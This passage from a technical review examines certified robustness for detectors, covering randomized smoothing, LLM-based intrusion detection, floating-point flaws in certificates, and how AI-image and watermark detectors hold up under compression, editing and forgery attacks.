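The results apply to certificates that use only the vote shares and must hold for every base detector. Kumar and colleagues note that a certificate that uses more information about the detector could be larger. They also suggest making the noise depend on the input, as Sun and colleagues later did. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant in the l∞ norm, such as SortNet, avoid the limit because they use no smoothing.

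A large picture may also tolerate more noise than a small one. Cohen and colleagues argued that averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of the noise, so σ could grow in proportion to √d without changing the vote, which would keep the l∞ radius constant. Kumar and colleagues tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels. At σ = 0.12, the larger versions had larger certified radii, even in lp norms with p > 2, because the classifier tolerated noise better.

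This advantage disappeared when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25. The typical l2 radius was hardly larger on ImageNet, so the l∞ radius shrank almost as fast as 1/√d. ImageNet pictures are larger, but the task is also harder, because classifiers must separate 1,000 classes instead of 10 and need some of the extra detail to do so. A defect detector looks for small marks on a large picture, so it probably resembles ImageNet more than an enlarged CIFAR-10.

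### Intrusion detection, where d is small

The factor √d matters much less for a table of traffic features than for images. Li's certificate covers only the features that a remote attacker sets directly. There are at most 27 of these, so the factor is at most 5.2, compared with 388 for ImageNet.

Li's system converts each connection's features to text and passes the text to an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify traffic by type. The system adds noise to the feature values before converting them to text, so the certificate covers changes to features, not embeddings. Li assumes an attacker can change each directly settable feature by up to 0.05 after rescaling, and counts the test inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a radius of at least 0.05√d.

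| Dataset | Features the attacker sets | Required l2 radius | Covered, LLaMA3-8B | Covered, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, standard training | 27 | 0.260 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| RT-IoT2022, more noisy training copies | 27 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

Restricting the certificate to these features keeps the required radius small enough to be practical. HIKARI-2021 has 82 features and RT-IoT2022 has 83, and covering all of them would require a radius of about 0.45. With 200 noisy copies at σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.46, so an input would be certified only if the detector classified all 200 copies the same way.

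Coverage depends heavily on training with noisy data. On the first two datasets, at the easier radius of 0.05, the models certified 14% to 57% of inputs without it and 68% to 100% with it. Li's standard recipe adds two noisy copies of every training example. When this failed on RT-IoT2022, Li doubled the copies to four, and coverage rose from about 3% to 65%. But the same change reduced LLaMA3's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 at radius 0.05 from 76% to 61%.

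It is less clear that noise on the attacker's features gives a better vote than noise on all features. With one model, the certified share at radius 0.05 was 76% with noise on the attacker's features and 4% with noise on all features, but that model had trained only on the first kind of noise. Compared with a model trained with noise on all features, the first kind was ahead on CIC-IDS-2018 by 19 points for LLaMA3 and 4 for Qwen3. On HIKARI-2021, it was behind for LLaMA3, at 82% against 99%. The certificate from noise on all features also covers more attacks.

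The coverage figures come from between 120 and 168 connections per dataset, so most are uncertain by 7 to 9 points either way. The budget of 0.05 is also hard to interpret, because Li describes the rescaling both as setting each feature's standard deviation to 1 and as setting its range to 1. Under the second description, switching a yes-or-no flag in a packet header is a perturbation of l2 length 1, more than twice the largest radius that 200 copies can certify, so the guarantee covers small adjustments to sizes and delays but not a changed flag.

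Li names a direct l∞ certificate based on uniform noise as an open problem. Under Kumar and colleagues' bound, uniform noise at σ = 0.25 can't certify an l∞ radius above 0.035 on 25 features or 0.032 on 27. Both limits are below the budget of 0.05 that Gaussian noise already covers for most inputs.

### Noise scaled by direction

A designer can stretch the ball by adding more noise to some coordinates than to others. If coordinate i gets noise with standard deviation σᵢ, dividing each coordinate by its σᵢ turns the noise back into ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The smoothing theorem then applies, and under majority vote the certificate covers every change with

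√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

When the Gaussian noise has a different σ for each feature, the certified region is an ellipsoid. If 99% of the vote goes to one class, a packet delay with σ = 0.5 can change by up to 1.16 when nothing else changes, and a port number with σ = 0.05 by up to 0.12. Such noise is useful when the detector tolerates more change in some features than in others. The noise needed to certify an l∞ budget still grows with dimension, because Blum and colleagues' theorem covers every noise distribution.

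Li's method is the extreme case because it adds no noise to the features that the attacker doesn't set, and its certificate holds only if those features stay unchanged. For comparison, Li also added noise at σ = 0.05 to those features and kept σ = 0.25 for the rest. This changed the certified share at radius 0.05 by at most 2 points across six combinations of model and dataset, and Li concludes that the extra noise brings no advantage.

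The ellipsoid formula suggests that adding noise to the features outside the attacker's control leaves the certified radius for the attacker's features unchanged and also certifies changes to the other features, up to a fifth of that radius. A little noise on every feature would therefore give some protection, with almost no downside, if the list of features the attacker controls turned out to be incomplete.

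### When the attacker can shift time

For some data no ellipsoid fits the harmless changes. If a sensor records a single spike of height 1, moving the spike one step earlier changes the series by √2 in l2 norm, although its shape stays the same. Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a distance that ignores such shifts, so it is 0 between these two series. It stretches and compresses the series in time, within a window of w steps, until they match as well as possible, and then takes the l2 norm of the remaining differences.

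*Fortifying Time Series* converts an l2 certificate for an anomaly detector into a DTW certificate, whereas *RS-Del* changed the noise itself to suit edits to text. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Percentile smoothing gives an l2 radius r within which the smoothed anomaly score stays on the same side of the threshold.
2. For each time step, find the highest and lowest values of the recorded series within w steps. These limits form an envelope around the series, and shifts within the window stay inside it.
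3. Measure how far an altered series sticks out of the envelope, in l2 norm. By a known result, the Keogh lower bound, this is never more than the DTW distance.
4. Find the smallest amount e by which any series outside the l2 ball must stick out. Every series with a DTW distance below e then lies inside the ball, where the l2 certificate applies.

The slack at each step is the distance the series can move before it leaves the envelope, and R is the l2 norm of the slacks. If r is at most R, an attacker can leave the l2 ball of radius r while staying inside the envelope, so there is no certificate. A certificate therefore requires a series smooth enough that R is less than r, which rules out most series with sharp spikes.

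### An error in the time-warping radius

When r is above R, *Fortifying Time Series* places everything that sticks out at the single step with the largest slack, M, and obtains

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

An attacker can do better by spreading the excess over all the steps in proportion to their slacks. The altered series then reaches the edge of the l2 ball while exceeding the slacks by an l2 distance of only r − R, which is the minimum by the triangle inequality. For example, a series of 50 steps with a slack of 0.1 at each has R = 0.71. If r = 1, the published formula gives a radius of 0.61, but the argument supports only 0.29.

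The published radii use the larger formula, so the proof doesn't establish them. Some are also too large for the stated settings. With 1,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.001, r can't exceed 1.23 and e is never larger than r, but the highest reported radius is 2.35.

Both formulas give a positive radius exactly when r exceeds R, so the share of inputs with a radius above zero is the same under either. The table gives this share for five of the 24 combinations of dataset and detector. The F1-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and a perfect score is 1.

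| Dataset and detector | F1 without smoothing | F1 with smoothing | Inputs with a radius above 0 | Reported mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.5% | 0.189 |
| UCR-1, DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 74.9% | 0.351 |
| SMAP, COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.1% | 0.037 |
| SWAN, TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 10.6% | 0.013 |
| Credit card fraud, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |

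The last row has the highest certified share of all 24 combinations, but the smoothed detector is useless, with an AUC of 30%.

*Fortifying Time Series* also attacked the COUTA detector on four datasets with a DTW budget of 1.0, far above the mean certified radii of 0.06 to 0.18 reported for those datasets. On UCR-1, the F1-score under attack was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with ordinary l2 smoothing and 0.948 with the DTW method. The DTW method also led on the other three datasets, by 7 to 11 points.

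The DTW method's denoiser probably explains the difference, and an l2 certificate could use the same denoiser. The new certificate can't explain the difference, because it changes only the reported radius and not the decision. At a fixed threshold, the median score also gives the same decision as a majority vote.

The number of coordinates also limits this certificate. Each additional time step or channel adds its slack to R, and for steady fluctuations R grows like the square root of the number of coordinates. On a set of server measurements with a window of 4 steps, the share of inputs with a radius above zero fell from 93% for series of 10 steps to 78% for 50 steps and 41% for 200 steps.

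## When the computed radius is wrong

The theorems behind these certificates assume exact real arithmetic. A computer rounds the result of each operation, to about 7 significant digits in the common 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit one. The computed radius can therefore be too large even when the theorem is correct.

### Rounding in the radius formula

For a linear detector the radius formula is exact, so rounding the result up gives a false certificate. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) presents an attack that exploits this. The attack moves an input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of perturbations that differ from that move only in their last digits. It succeeds if one of them flips the decision and is no longer than the computed radius.

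Rounding also affects the measured length of the attack, so Jin and colleagues count successes in two ways. The first measures the length with ordinary software. The second uses an upper bound on the true length, so it includes only attacks that are certainly inside the radius. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time by the first count and 5% by the second. On linear classifiers trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, the highest rates were 23.2% and 0.16%.

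These violations are real but tiny. In one example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 and an attack of length 333.6087764918924 succeeded. Jin and colleagues also constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000, though the radius itself was above 10¹⁶, so the relative error was still tiny. Because absolute errors can be this large, subtracting a fixed safety margin is not a sound repair. They instead use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards. Reporting the lower limit of the radius cut the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

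Two neural network verifiers also failed. By the first count, they certified 2.6% and 15.8% of the radii at which an attack had already changed the network's answer.

Jin and colleagues report fooling smoothed classifiers on up to 21.1% of certified images, but that result is doubtful. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce it. They point out that Jin and colleagues judged each altered image by a plain vote over noisy copies and tried many alterations, so some votes would be wrong by chance. With 10,000 copies instead of 100, the attack's success rate fell to 4.8%, which fits this explanation.

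### How rounding reveals the original input

Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem with smoothing. The proof relies on overlap between the noisy copies of an input and those of an altered input, but in floating-point arithmetic the two sets may share almost no points.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding noise of −0.701 to a pixel value of 0.824 gives 0.123. Adding noise of 0.0123 to a pixel value of 0 gives 0.0123, which no three-digit noise added to 0.824 can produce, because −0.812 gives 0.012 and −0.811 gives 0.013. A detector can exploit this by subtracting 0.824 from the noisy value and adding it back. This leaves 0.123 unchanged but turns 0.0123 into −0.812 and then 0.012, which shows that the original value was not 0.824.

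Voráček and Hein ran this test in ordinary floating-point arithmetic with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. Practically every copy passed for a pixel value of 210/255, or about 0.82, but only 46% passed for a pixel value of 0. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 0.82, yet the smoothed decision is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

A detector can apply the test to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and output yes only if all of them pass. Raising 512 of the values by one brightness step, an l2 change of 0.09, cut the share of yes outputs from nearly 100% to at most 20%.

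They then built a classifier that stores 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. If a noisy input passes the test for a stored image, the classifier returns that image's label. Otherwise, the label depends on whether the first colour value is above one half. At σ = 1, smoothing certified the correct label at radius 3 for all 1,000 images. But every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Moving the first colour value by 240 brightness steps makes the fallback rule give the wrong label, and lowering every other value by one step makes the image fail the test. The whole change has length 0.97.

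Nobody would train such a classifier by accident. Voráček and Hein found no substantial errors in the certificates of ordinary networks, but they worry about a dishonest supplier who knows the test images in advance. The supplier could add the lookup to a normal network, which would then receive false certificates on the test images and behave normally on other inputs.

### Rounding the noisy input first

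The repair is to round every noisy value to a whole brightness step before the detector receives it. The rounding then counts as part of the base detector, so the smoothing theorem applies to the two together. Rounding a computed Gaussian number would still leave errors in the random number generator, so Voráček and Hein draw the rounded noise directly. They calculate the probability of each step to high precision and choose among the steps with random integers. In the one-pixel example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which is below 0.82 and so consistent with the different decision at 0.

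The repair barely changes the certificates of ordinary networks. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without it. Certification time rose only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per image because Voráček and Hein drew the noise once and reused it for every image. With new noise for each image, it took 31.7 seconds. On ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies, the time rose from 8.65 to 129 seconds, though they consider the slow sampling an implementation problem.

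The method suits images because pixel values already lie on a grid. For other data, they suggest certifying the nearest grid point and subtracting its distance from the input. With 3,072 coordinates and steps of 0.001, that distance is at most 0.028. (They give 0.055, twice what their formula yields.)

### Lipschitz certificates in floating point

Voráček and Hein expected rounding to matter little for Lipschitz networks, whose layers do not magnify errors much. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof. The certifier makes no rounding errors, but the network it certifies runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

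Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, at radii of at most about 0.000002. A search of the ordinary test images found none at the radii people normally certify, 0.141 to 0.3.

The result changes if an attacker can edit the weights. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This would change almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors remain after the cancellation. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found an attack within that radius for 24 of those images. A similar edit to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

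Using a larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem, because rounding can make the score jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray's corrected check instead subtracts the possible errors from the margin. Let m be the computed gap between the top class and a rival, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of that gap. The check certifies a radius ε if, for every rival,

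m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds how much rounding can change the gap at the received input, and E₂ bounds that change at any altered input within ε. Murray calculates both layer by layer, adding each layer's new rounding error to the error from earlier layers. If the check succeeds, the 32-bit network gives the same answer on every representable input within ε, and no intermediate number becomes too large to store.

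L must also be an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. Power iteration, a common way to calculate a layer's spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Murray uses a method that approaches the norm from above and accounts for its own rounding error.

The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks under standard rounding rules. A proof assistant checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

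### How much radius the correction costs

The table gives the share of test inputs certified at a fixed radius. The last column uses an extra 64-bit run of the network on each input to measure some of the rounding error, instead of assuming its worst-case value.

| Dataset and radius | Ignoring network rounding | Corrected check | Corrected, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
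| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST-ByClass, 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The radius lost is (E₁ + E₂)/L. Murray reports the average of E₁ + E₂ divided by the average of Lε, and multiplying this ratio by ε gives a rough estimate of the loss. The ratio is 0.08 for EMNIST-ByClass, a set of handwritten characters, so the loss is about 0.02. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is 1.09, so the loss is about 0.15, more than the radius to be certified.

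Both networks have the same hidden layers, but the bound on rounding error grows with the length of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are much longer relative to the radius. The search found no false certificate among the CIFAR-10 test images before the weights were edited, so most of the loss probably comes from a loose bound rather than real errors.

In 16-bit arithmetic, the corrected check certifies nothing. Many large models run in 16-bit formats, but their hardware often adds up the products in 32 bits, which reduces the error. Murray leaves that case to future work.

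### Counting the false certificates

Even with perfect arithmetic, each randomized smoothing certificate can be false with probability up to α. At the usual α = 0.001, a million certified inputs can include up to 1,000 false certificates on average. Reusing the same noise for all inputs doesn't change this average, but one unrepresentative noise sample can then make many certificates false at once.

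Most of the errors would be small. With p = 0.99, σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, the procedure overstates the radius by more than 0.01 only about twice in 100,000 runs. Even when the procedure overstates the vote, the computed radius may be smaller than the true one, because the formula assumes the worst possible detector.

An operator who wants at most a 0.1% chance of any false certificate among a million inputs can set α to one in a billion. With 10,000 copies, this lowers the largest possible radius from 3.2σ to 2.9σ.

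### Repeated attempts and predictable noise

The limit α applies to one certificate for one input. If α is 0.001, an attacker can submit the same input 1,000 times, and the system draws new noise each time, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This matters most for a system that refuses inputs with a small radius, since one false certificate may be enough to get an attack accepted.

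The operator therefore has to divide α among all submissions, much as Voráček divides it among successive looks at the same vote. Under his schedule, the k-th submission would get α/(k(k + 1)), and these shares never add up to more than α. By the millionth submission, the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify would have fallen only to 2.7σ.

Everyday decisions are easier to exploit because they use fewer noisy copies. If the detector raises an alarm on an average of 55% of the noisy copies of an attack within the certified radius, a vote over 100 copies fails to reach a majority 18% of the time. An attacker with ten attempts then has an 87% chance of evading the detector at least once. Treating close votes as alarms prevents most of these evasions.

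The theorem also assumes that the attacker chooses the input without knowing the noise. If the detector always uses the same 100 noise patterns and an attacker learns them, the attacker can repeat the vote offline and adjust the input until most of the 100 noisy copies raise no alarm. The detector counts only those copies, so it raises no alarm even if a majority vote over all possible noise would.

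A live detector should therefore draw unpredictable noise after each input arrives. Reusing noise reduces the computation needed for Voráček and Hein's repair and is fine for measuring a fixed test set, but it is risky in a live system. An operator could also derive the noise from a secret key and the input, so that resubmitting an identical file gives an identical vote. The attacker could still get new noise by changing one pixel slightly.

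### Which input the radius describes

A certified radius applies to the values the proof takes as input, which may not be the values the attacker controls. Image systems often normalise pixel values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes any change to the pixels four times as long, so a radius of 1 proved on the normalised values is only 0.25 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, or about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale. Comparing the 1 directly with a radius measured on 0 to 1 pixels therefore overstates the protection fourfold.

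If each colour channel is normalised by its own standard deviation, multiplying the radius by the smallest standard deviation safely converts it to the original pixel units. The same problem arises with tables of measurements. Murray's radius of 0.1 on HIGGS, a set of particle-physics measurements, allows a single feature to change by up to a tenth of its standard deviation, which is a different physical amount for each feature.

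Resizing a picture can shrink or enlarge the radius. Halving the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels reduces the l2 length of any change by at least half, so a radius of 0.5 on the small picture guarantees 1.0 on the original. Keeping only one pixel from each block gives no such gain, because an attacker can confine the change to the pixels that are kept. Doubling the width and height by repeating pixels doubles the length of every change, which halves the radius guaranteed on the original.

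Many programs also round the resized values to whole brightness steps. A tiny change to the upload can then push many values across a rounding boundary. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this can increase the l2 length of the change by as much as 1.52, so a guarantee with a radius of 0.5 may no longer apply. Keeping the unrounded values avoids the problem.

A fixed crop is harmless, since it only discards pixels. But if another network chooses where to crop, a small change to the picture may move the crop by one pixel and alter almost every value the detector receives. The certificate does not cover such a change unless it also covers the choice of crop.

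With smoothing, the operator can avoid these conversions by adding the noise to the uploaded picture's pixels and treating all later steps as part of the base detector. The radius then applies to the decoded pixels, but not to the bytes of a compressed file, where changing one byte can alter many pixels.

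## Attacks outside the certified radius

A certificate gives no information about changes larger than its radius, and most changes people make to images are much larger. Compressing a photograph, blurring it slightly or shifting it by one pixel usually changes it by far more than any l2 radius that current methods can certify. Some detectors fail under such changes, and those that still work have no proof that they will.

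### How faint a certified change is

Engineers often describe damage to a picture by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a fainter change. If a picture has d values between 0 and 1, a change of l2 norm R has

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(d/R²).

With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 noisy copies, Jiang and colleagues cannot certify their watermark detector against changes with an l2 norm above about 0.32. Their images have 49,152 values, so this limit corresponds to a PSNR of 57 dB. Heavy JPEG compression often leaves a PSNR of around 30 dB, which means a change with a norm of 7, or 22 times the limit. These figures assume pixel values from 0 to 1, but Jiang and colleagues do not state the range they use. If it is −1 to 1, the limit is only 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 63 dB.

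| Change to a 128 by 128 colour picture | l2 norm | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Largest certifiable change at σ = 0.1 | 0.32 | 57 dB |
| Shift every value by one brightness step | 0.87 | 48 dB |
| Add random noise with a standard deviation of 5 steps | 4.3 | 34 dB |
| Shift every value by 8 steps | 7.0 | 30 dB |
| Raise every value by 0.4 | 89 | 8 dB |

Movement produces even larger l2 changes. If a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel can change a column of 224 pixels from black to white in all three channels. Nobody would notice the shift, but its l2 norm is √672, or about 26. Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier certified 29% of images at radius 3. Certifying a radius of 26 would need noise with σ = 6.8, even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label. Cropping a photograph and enlarging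 the rest moves nearly every edge in it, usually by more than one pixel.

### Compression and blur against AI-image detectors

AI-image detectors look for traces that image generators leave in their output, without relying on a watermark. Several recent detectors lose only a few percentage points under blur or compression.

The detector in *RED* (2026) kept most of its average precision under blur, compression, noise and reduced resolution. In *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026), accuracy on pictures from StarGAN, an older generator, was still above 92% at a JPEG quality of 30 out of 100. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a moderate loss for a detector that compares each picture with its reconstruction.

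| Detector | Measure | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | average precision | 98.0% | 92.4% (blur of 1 pixel) |
| RED | average precision | 98.0% | 96.5% (JPEG quality 50) |
| Noise residual clustering | accuracy | 97.0% | 92.4% (JPEG quality 30) |
| Reconstruction detector | AUC | 83.5% | 77.5% (compression) |

Average precision and AUC depend only on how a detector ranks the pictures. If compression lowers every score by the same amount, neither metric changes, but a detector with a fixed threshold starts to miss generated pictures. Accuracy is therefore closer to what an operator would experience.

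A detector that withstands one kind of damage may not withstand another. Blur did the most harm to RED. In *DailyBench* (2026), the detector FPD kept an accuracy above 91% on several generators after a blur five pixels wide, while several competitors lost more than 10 points. But at JPEG quality 50, FPD's accuracy was 74% on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 82% on FLUX.2 and 85% on Z-Image. A perturbation's l2 norm also predicts its harm poorly. RED's test noise has an l2 norm of about 9 on a 256 by 256 picture, yet RED's average precision was still 95.7%.

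File formats can distort these tests. In one common benchmark, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are lossless PNG files, so compression at first changes the generated pictures more. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* describes a detector that appeared to improve by 2.2 points under compression. Saving every file at quality 95 before the test halved this gain, and pictures from one old generator accounted for almost all of the rest.

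An attacker may not need to alter a generated picture to evade a detector. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) tested 15 published detectors, as released, on a new collection of photographs and of pictures from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Twelve detectors flagged fewer than 12% of the generated pictures. The one that flagged the most, 51%, also flagged 45% of the real photographs. Retraining one detector, AIDE, on 12,660 images from the same collection raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 87.1%. Its design could evidently detect the traces of new generators, but its old training data had not contained them. Certificates around individual pictures do not protect against this failure, because the detector already misclassifies the unaltered picture.

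### Watermarks under generative editing

Image editors built on generative models can replace an object, a background or the whole style of a picture on written request. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested five such editors on eight watermarks. Most of the watermarks hide a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model generates the picture, and the detector works backwards from the picture to estimate that noise.

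None of the edits targeted the watermark. Lee and Cho set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of about 1%. They measured the true positive rate after the edit alone, and again after adding one of seven further distortions. The ranges in the table cover the five editors.

| Watermark | TPR after an edit | TPR after an edit and a distortion (mean of seven) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63.2–80.4% | 35.6–47.1% |
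| PRC | 99.4–100% | 80.0–92.8% |
| ZoDiac | 98.6–100% | 81.8–90.8% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93.4–96.5% |
| HSQR | 100% | 99.1–99.7% |
| TAG, T2S and Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99.7–99.9% |

These edits are very large in l2 norm. Changing a tenth of the values in a 512 by 512 colour picture by 0.3 each gives a norm of 84. Seven of the eight watermarks still survived at least 98.6% of the edits.

The seven distortions were brightness changes, contrast changes, JPEG compression, blur, a denoising filter, and two neural networks that compress a picture and rebuild it. They did not include cropping. Rebuilding is a mild form of regeneration, an attack in which a generative model redraws a picture to remove its watermark. For TAG, T2S and Gaussian Shading, the mean over the seven distortions is high enough that the rate under each must be at least 97%.

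Repeated editing did more damage. Five successive edits with one editor reduced Tree-Ring's detection rate from 98% to 6%, while five of the watermarks were still at 100%. For four of those five, though, the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked pictures, measured in standard deviations, was shrinking. The first edit removed between 30% and 44% of this gap for the six watermarks where Lee and Cho could measure it reliably. An attacker who targets the watermark would therefore start from a smaller gap, even where the detection rate is still 100%.

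### Why the radius cannot keep growing

Larger certificates would cover more of these changes, but the distance between inputs that need different answers limits how large certificates can be. If a marked picture is a distance W from its unmarked original, the marked picture's evasion radius and the original's forgery radius can add up to at most W, so at least one of them is W/2 or less. The same limit applies to a scratched product and a faultless one.

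For a watermark added to a finished picture, W is the length of the watermark. At a PSNR of 40 dB, a watermark on a 128 by 128 colour picture has length 2.2, so no detector can certify a radius above 1.1 against both removal and forgery. Halving a length adds 6 dB, so a change certified in both directions must be at least 6 dB fainter than the watermark. To cover 30 dB compression in both directions, the watermark would need a PSNR of 24 dB, an average change of about 16 brightness steps per value, which is likely to be visible. A designer can give almost all of the distance to protection against removal, but the detector then has almost no certified protection against forgery.

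A forger can exploit the short distance. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* describes an attack that estimates the original from a watermarked picture, subtracts it, and adds the difference to another photograph. A single picture gives the forger most of the hidden message, and averaging over several gives a cleaner copy. Training the watermark to withstand noise made the attack easier, because the extracted pattern then contained more of the message. If the extraction is accurate, the forged change has about the same l2 norm as the watermark, so a detector could rule out the forgery only if it had very little certified protection against removal.

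This cap is much looser for a watermark that acts on the generator's starting noise. Changing the noise changes the picture's composition, so an almost identical picture without the mark need not exist. This may be one reason several of Lee and Cho's watermarks tolerate such large edits, although Tree-Ring also uses the starting noise and does not tolerate them.

A certified radius can be too large even when the certificate is sound. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that people saw a different class, while certified classifiers provably kept their original answers. Similarly, if a factory's detector is certified to raise no alarm within an l2 distance of 2 from a picture of a faultless product, it is guaranteed to miss a scratch that changes that picture by 1.73.

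### A limit on every detector

*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi et al., 2023) proves a related limit on error rates. Its attacker adds random noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model, without any knowledge of the detector.

The limit follows from the smoothing theorem, with the noise now on the attacker's side. Let a marked picture and its original lie W apart, and let the attacker add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the detector raises an alarm on a share p of the noisy marked pictures, it misses 1 − p of them. By the theorem, it must also raise an alarm on at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − W/σ) of the noisy originals, and these are false alarms. The sum of the two rates is smallest when Φ⁻¹(p) = W/(2σ), which gives

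miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 2Φ(−W/(2σ)).

Removing the noise before detection doesn't help, because a denoiser followed by a detector is itself a detector of noisy pictures, and the bound covers every such detector. For a collection of pictures, the same formula holds with W as the average distance.

| Noise σ | Lower bound on the two error rates together, W = 2.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001% |
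| 0.5 | 2.8% |
| 1.0 | 27% |
| 2.0 | 58% |

The bound implies a substantial detection error only when σ is about half of W or more. For a 40 dB watermark, that means σ of about 1, at which the diffusion model would have to invent most of the picture, and the theorem does not guarantee that the result resembles the original. For a watermark of length 0.5 (53 dB), the combined error reaches 32% at σ = 0.25, where a diffusion model can recover much more of the picture. Real detectors may also fail at lower noise levels, because the bound describes the best possible detector. Lee and Cho cite a similar result by Zhao and colleagues, who proved that regeneration removes watermarks whose change to the picture has a bounded l2 norm.

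Saberi and colleagues extended their argument to detectors that work without a watermark. W is then the smallest average distance achievable by pairing generated pictures with real photographs. As generated pictures come to match real photographs, W shrinks towards zero and the two error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

This limit assumes that the detector has only the picture and no record of its origin. It also counts false alarms on photographs that have gone through the same noise and denoising, which most genuine photographs have not. Finally, it requires W to be small in l2 norm, which is a strict condition. If two unrelated 128 by 128 photographs differ by 0.3 in a typical value, they are 67 apart, and at that distance the bound is practically zero at σ = 1. AIDE recovered after retraining, which is direct evidence that current generators still leave traces.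 The failures that Ding and colleagues measured therefore come mainly from outdated training data, though the limit may matter more as generators improve.

### Large certificates on wrong answers

An attacker who can exceed the certified radius may obtain a new certificate for the wrong answer. The linear detector with weights (3, 4) and threshold 5 raises an alarm at (3, 2), with a radius of 2.4. A change of length 4.8 in the direction opposite the weights moves this input to (0.12, −1.84). The score there is −7, so the detector raises no alarm, and the radius is again 2.4. A system that refuses inputs with a radius below 1 would accept both inputs.

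Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking Certified Defenses*, carried out such an attack on image classifiers. They used changes that are large in l2 norm but hard to notice, such as smooth shifts in colour and brightness that resemble faint shadows. They searched for altered images that were misclassified and far from any decision boundary, so that certified classifiers attached a large radius to the wrong label. The certificates were mathematically correct, since the classifier would give the same wrong label throughout the certified ball around the altered image.

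A large radius is therefore not evidence that an input is genuine or that the answer is right. Even without an attacker, AIDE, an outdated AI-image detector, accepted 99.9% of the new generated pictures as real when used as released. If it also did so with noise added, smoothing would certify nearly all of these mistakes.

A certificate can also be true without limiting errors. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) tested networks that infer intended movements from brain signals. An attack with a budget of 0.25 lowered accuracy by 25.7%, while the certificate remained valid for all nine people tested. The certificate states only that the output moves by at most L times the length of the input change. This is always true if L is a correct Lipschitz constant, so no attack could have violated it. A certified radius compares the possible movement with the margin, and a sound l2 radius would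 have ruled out any successful l2 attack shorter than the radius.

### Why smoothed detectors often survive anyway

Smoothing often protects a detector well beyond the certified radius. When Jiang and colleagues compressed watermarked pictures at JPEG quality 20, the original detector missed 25% of them. The smoothed detector used only 100 noisy copies per picture, and its miss rate stayed near zero at every quality from 99 down to 20.

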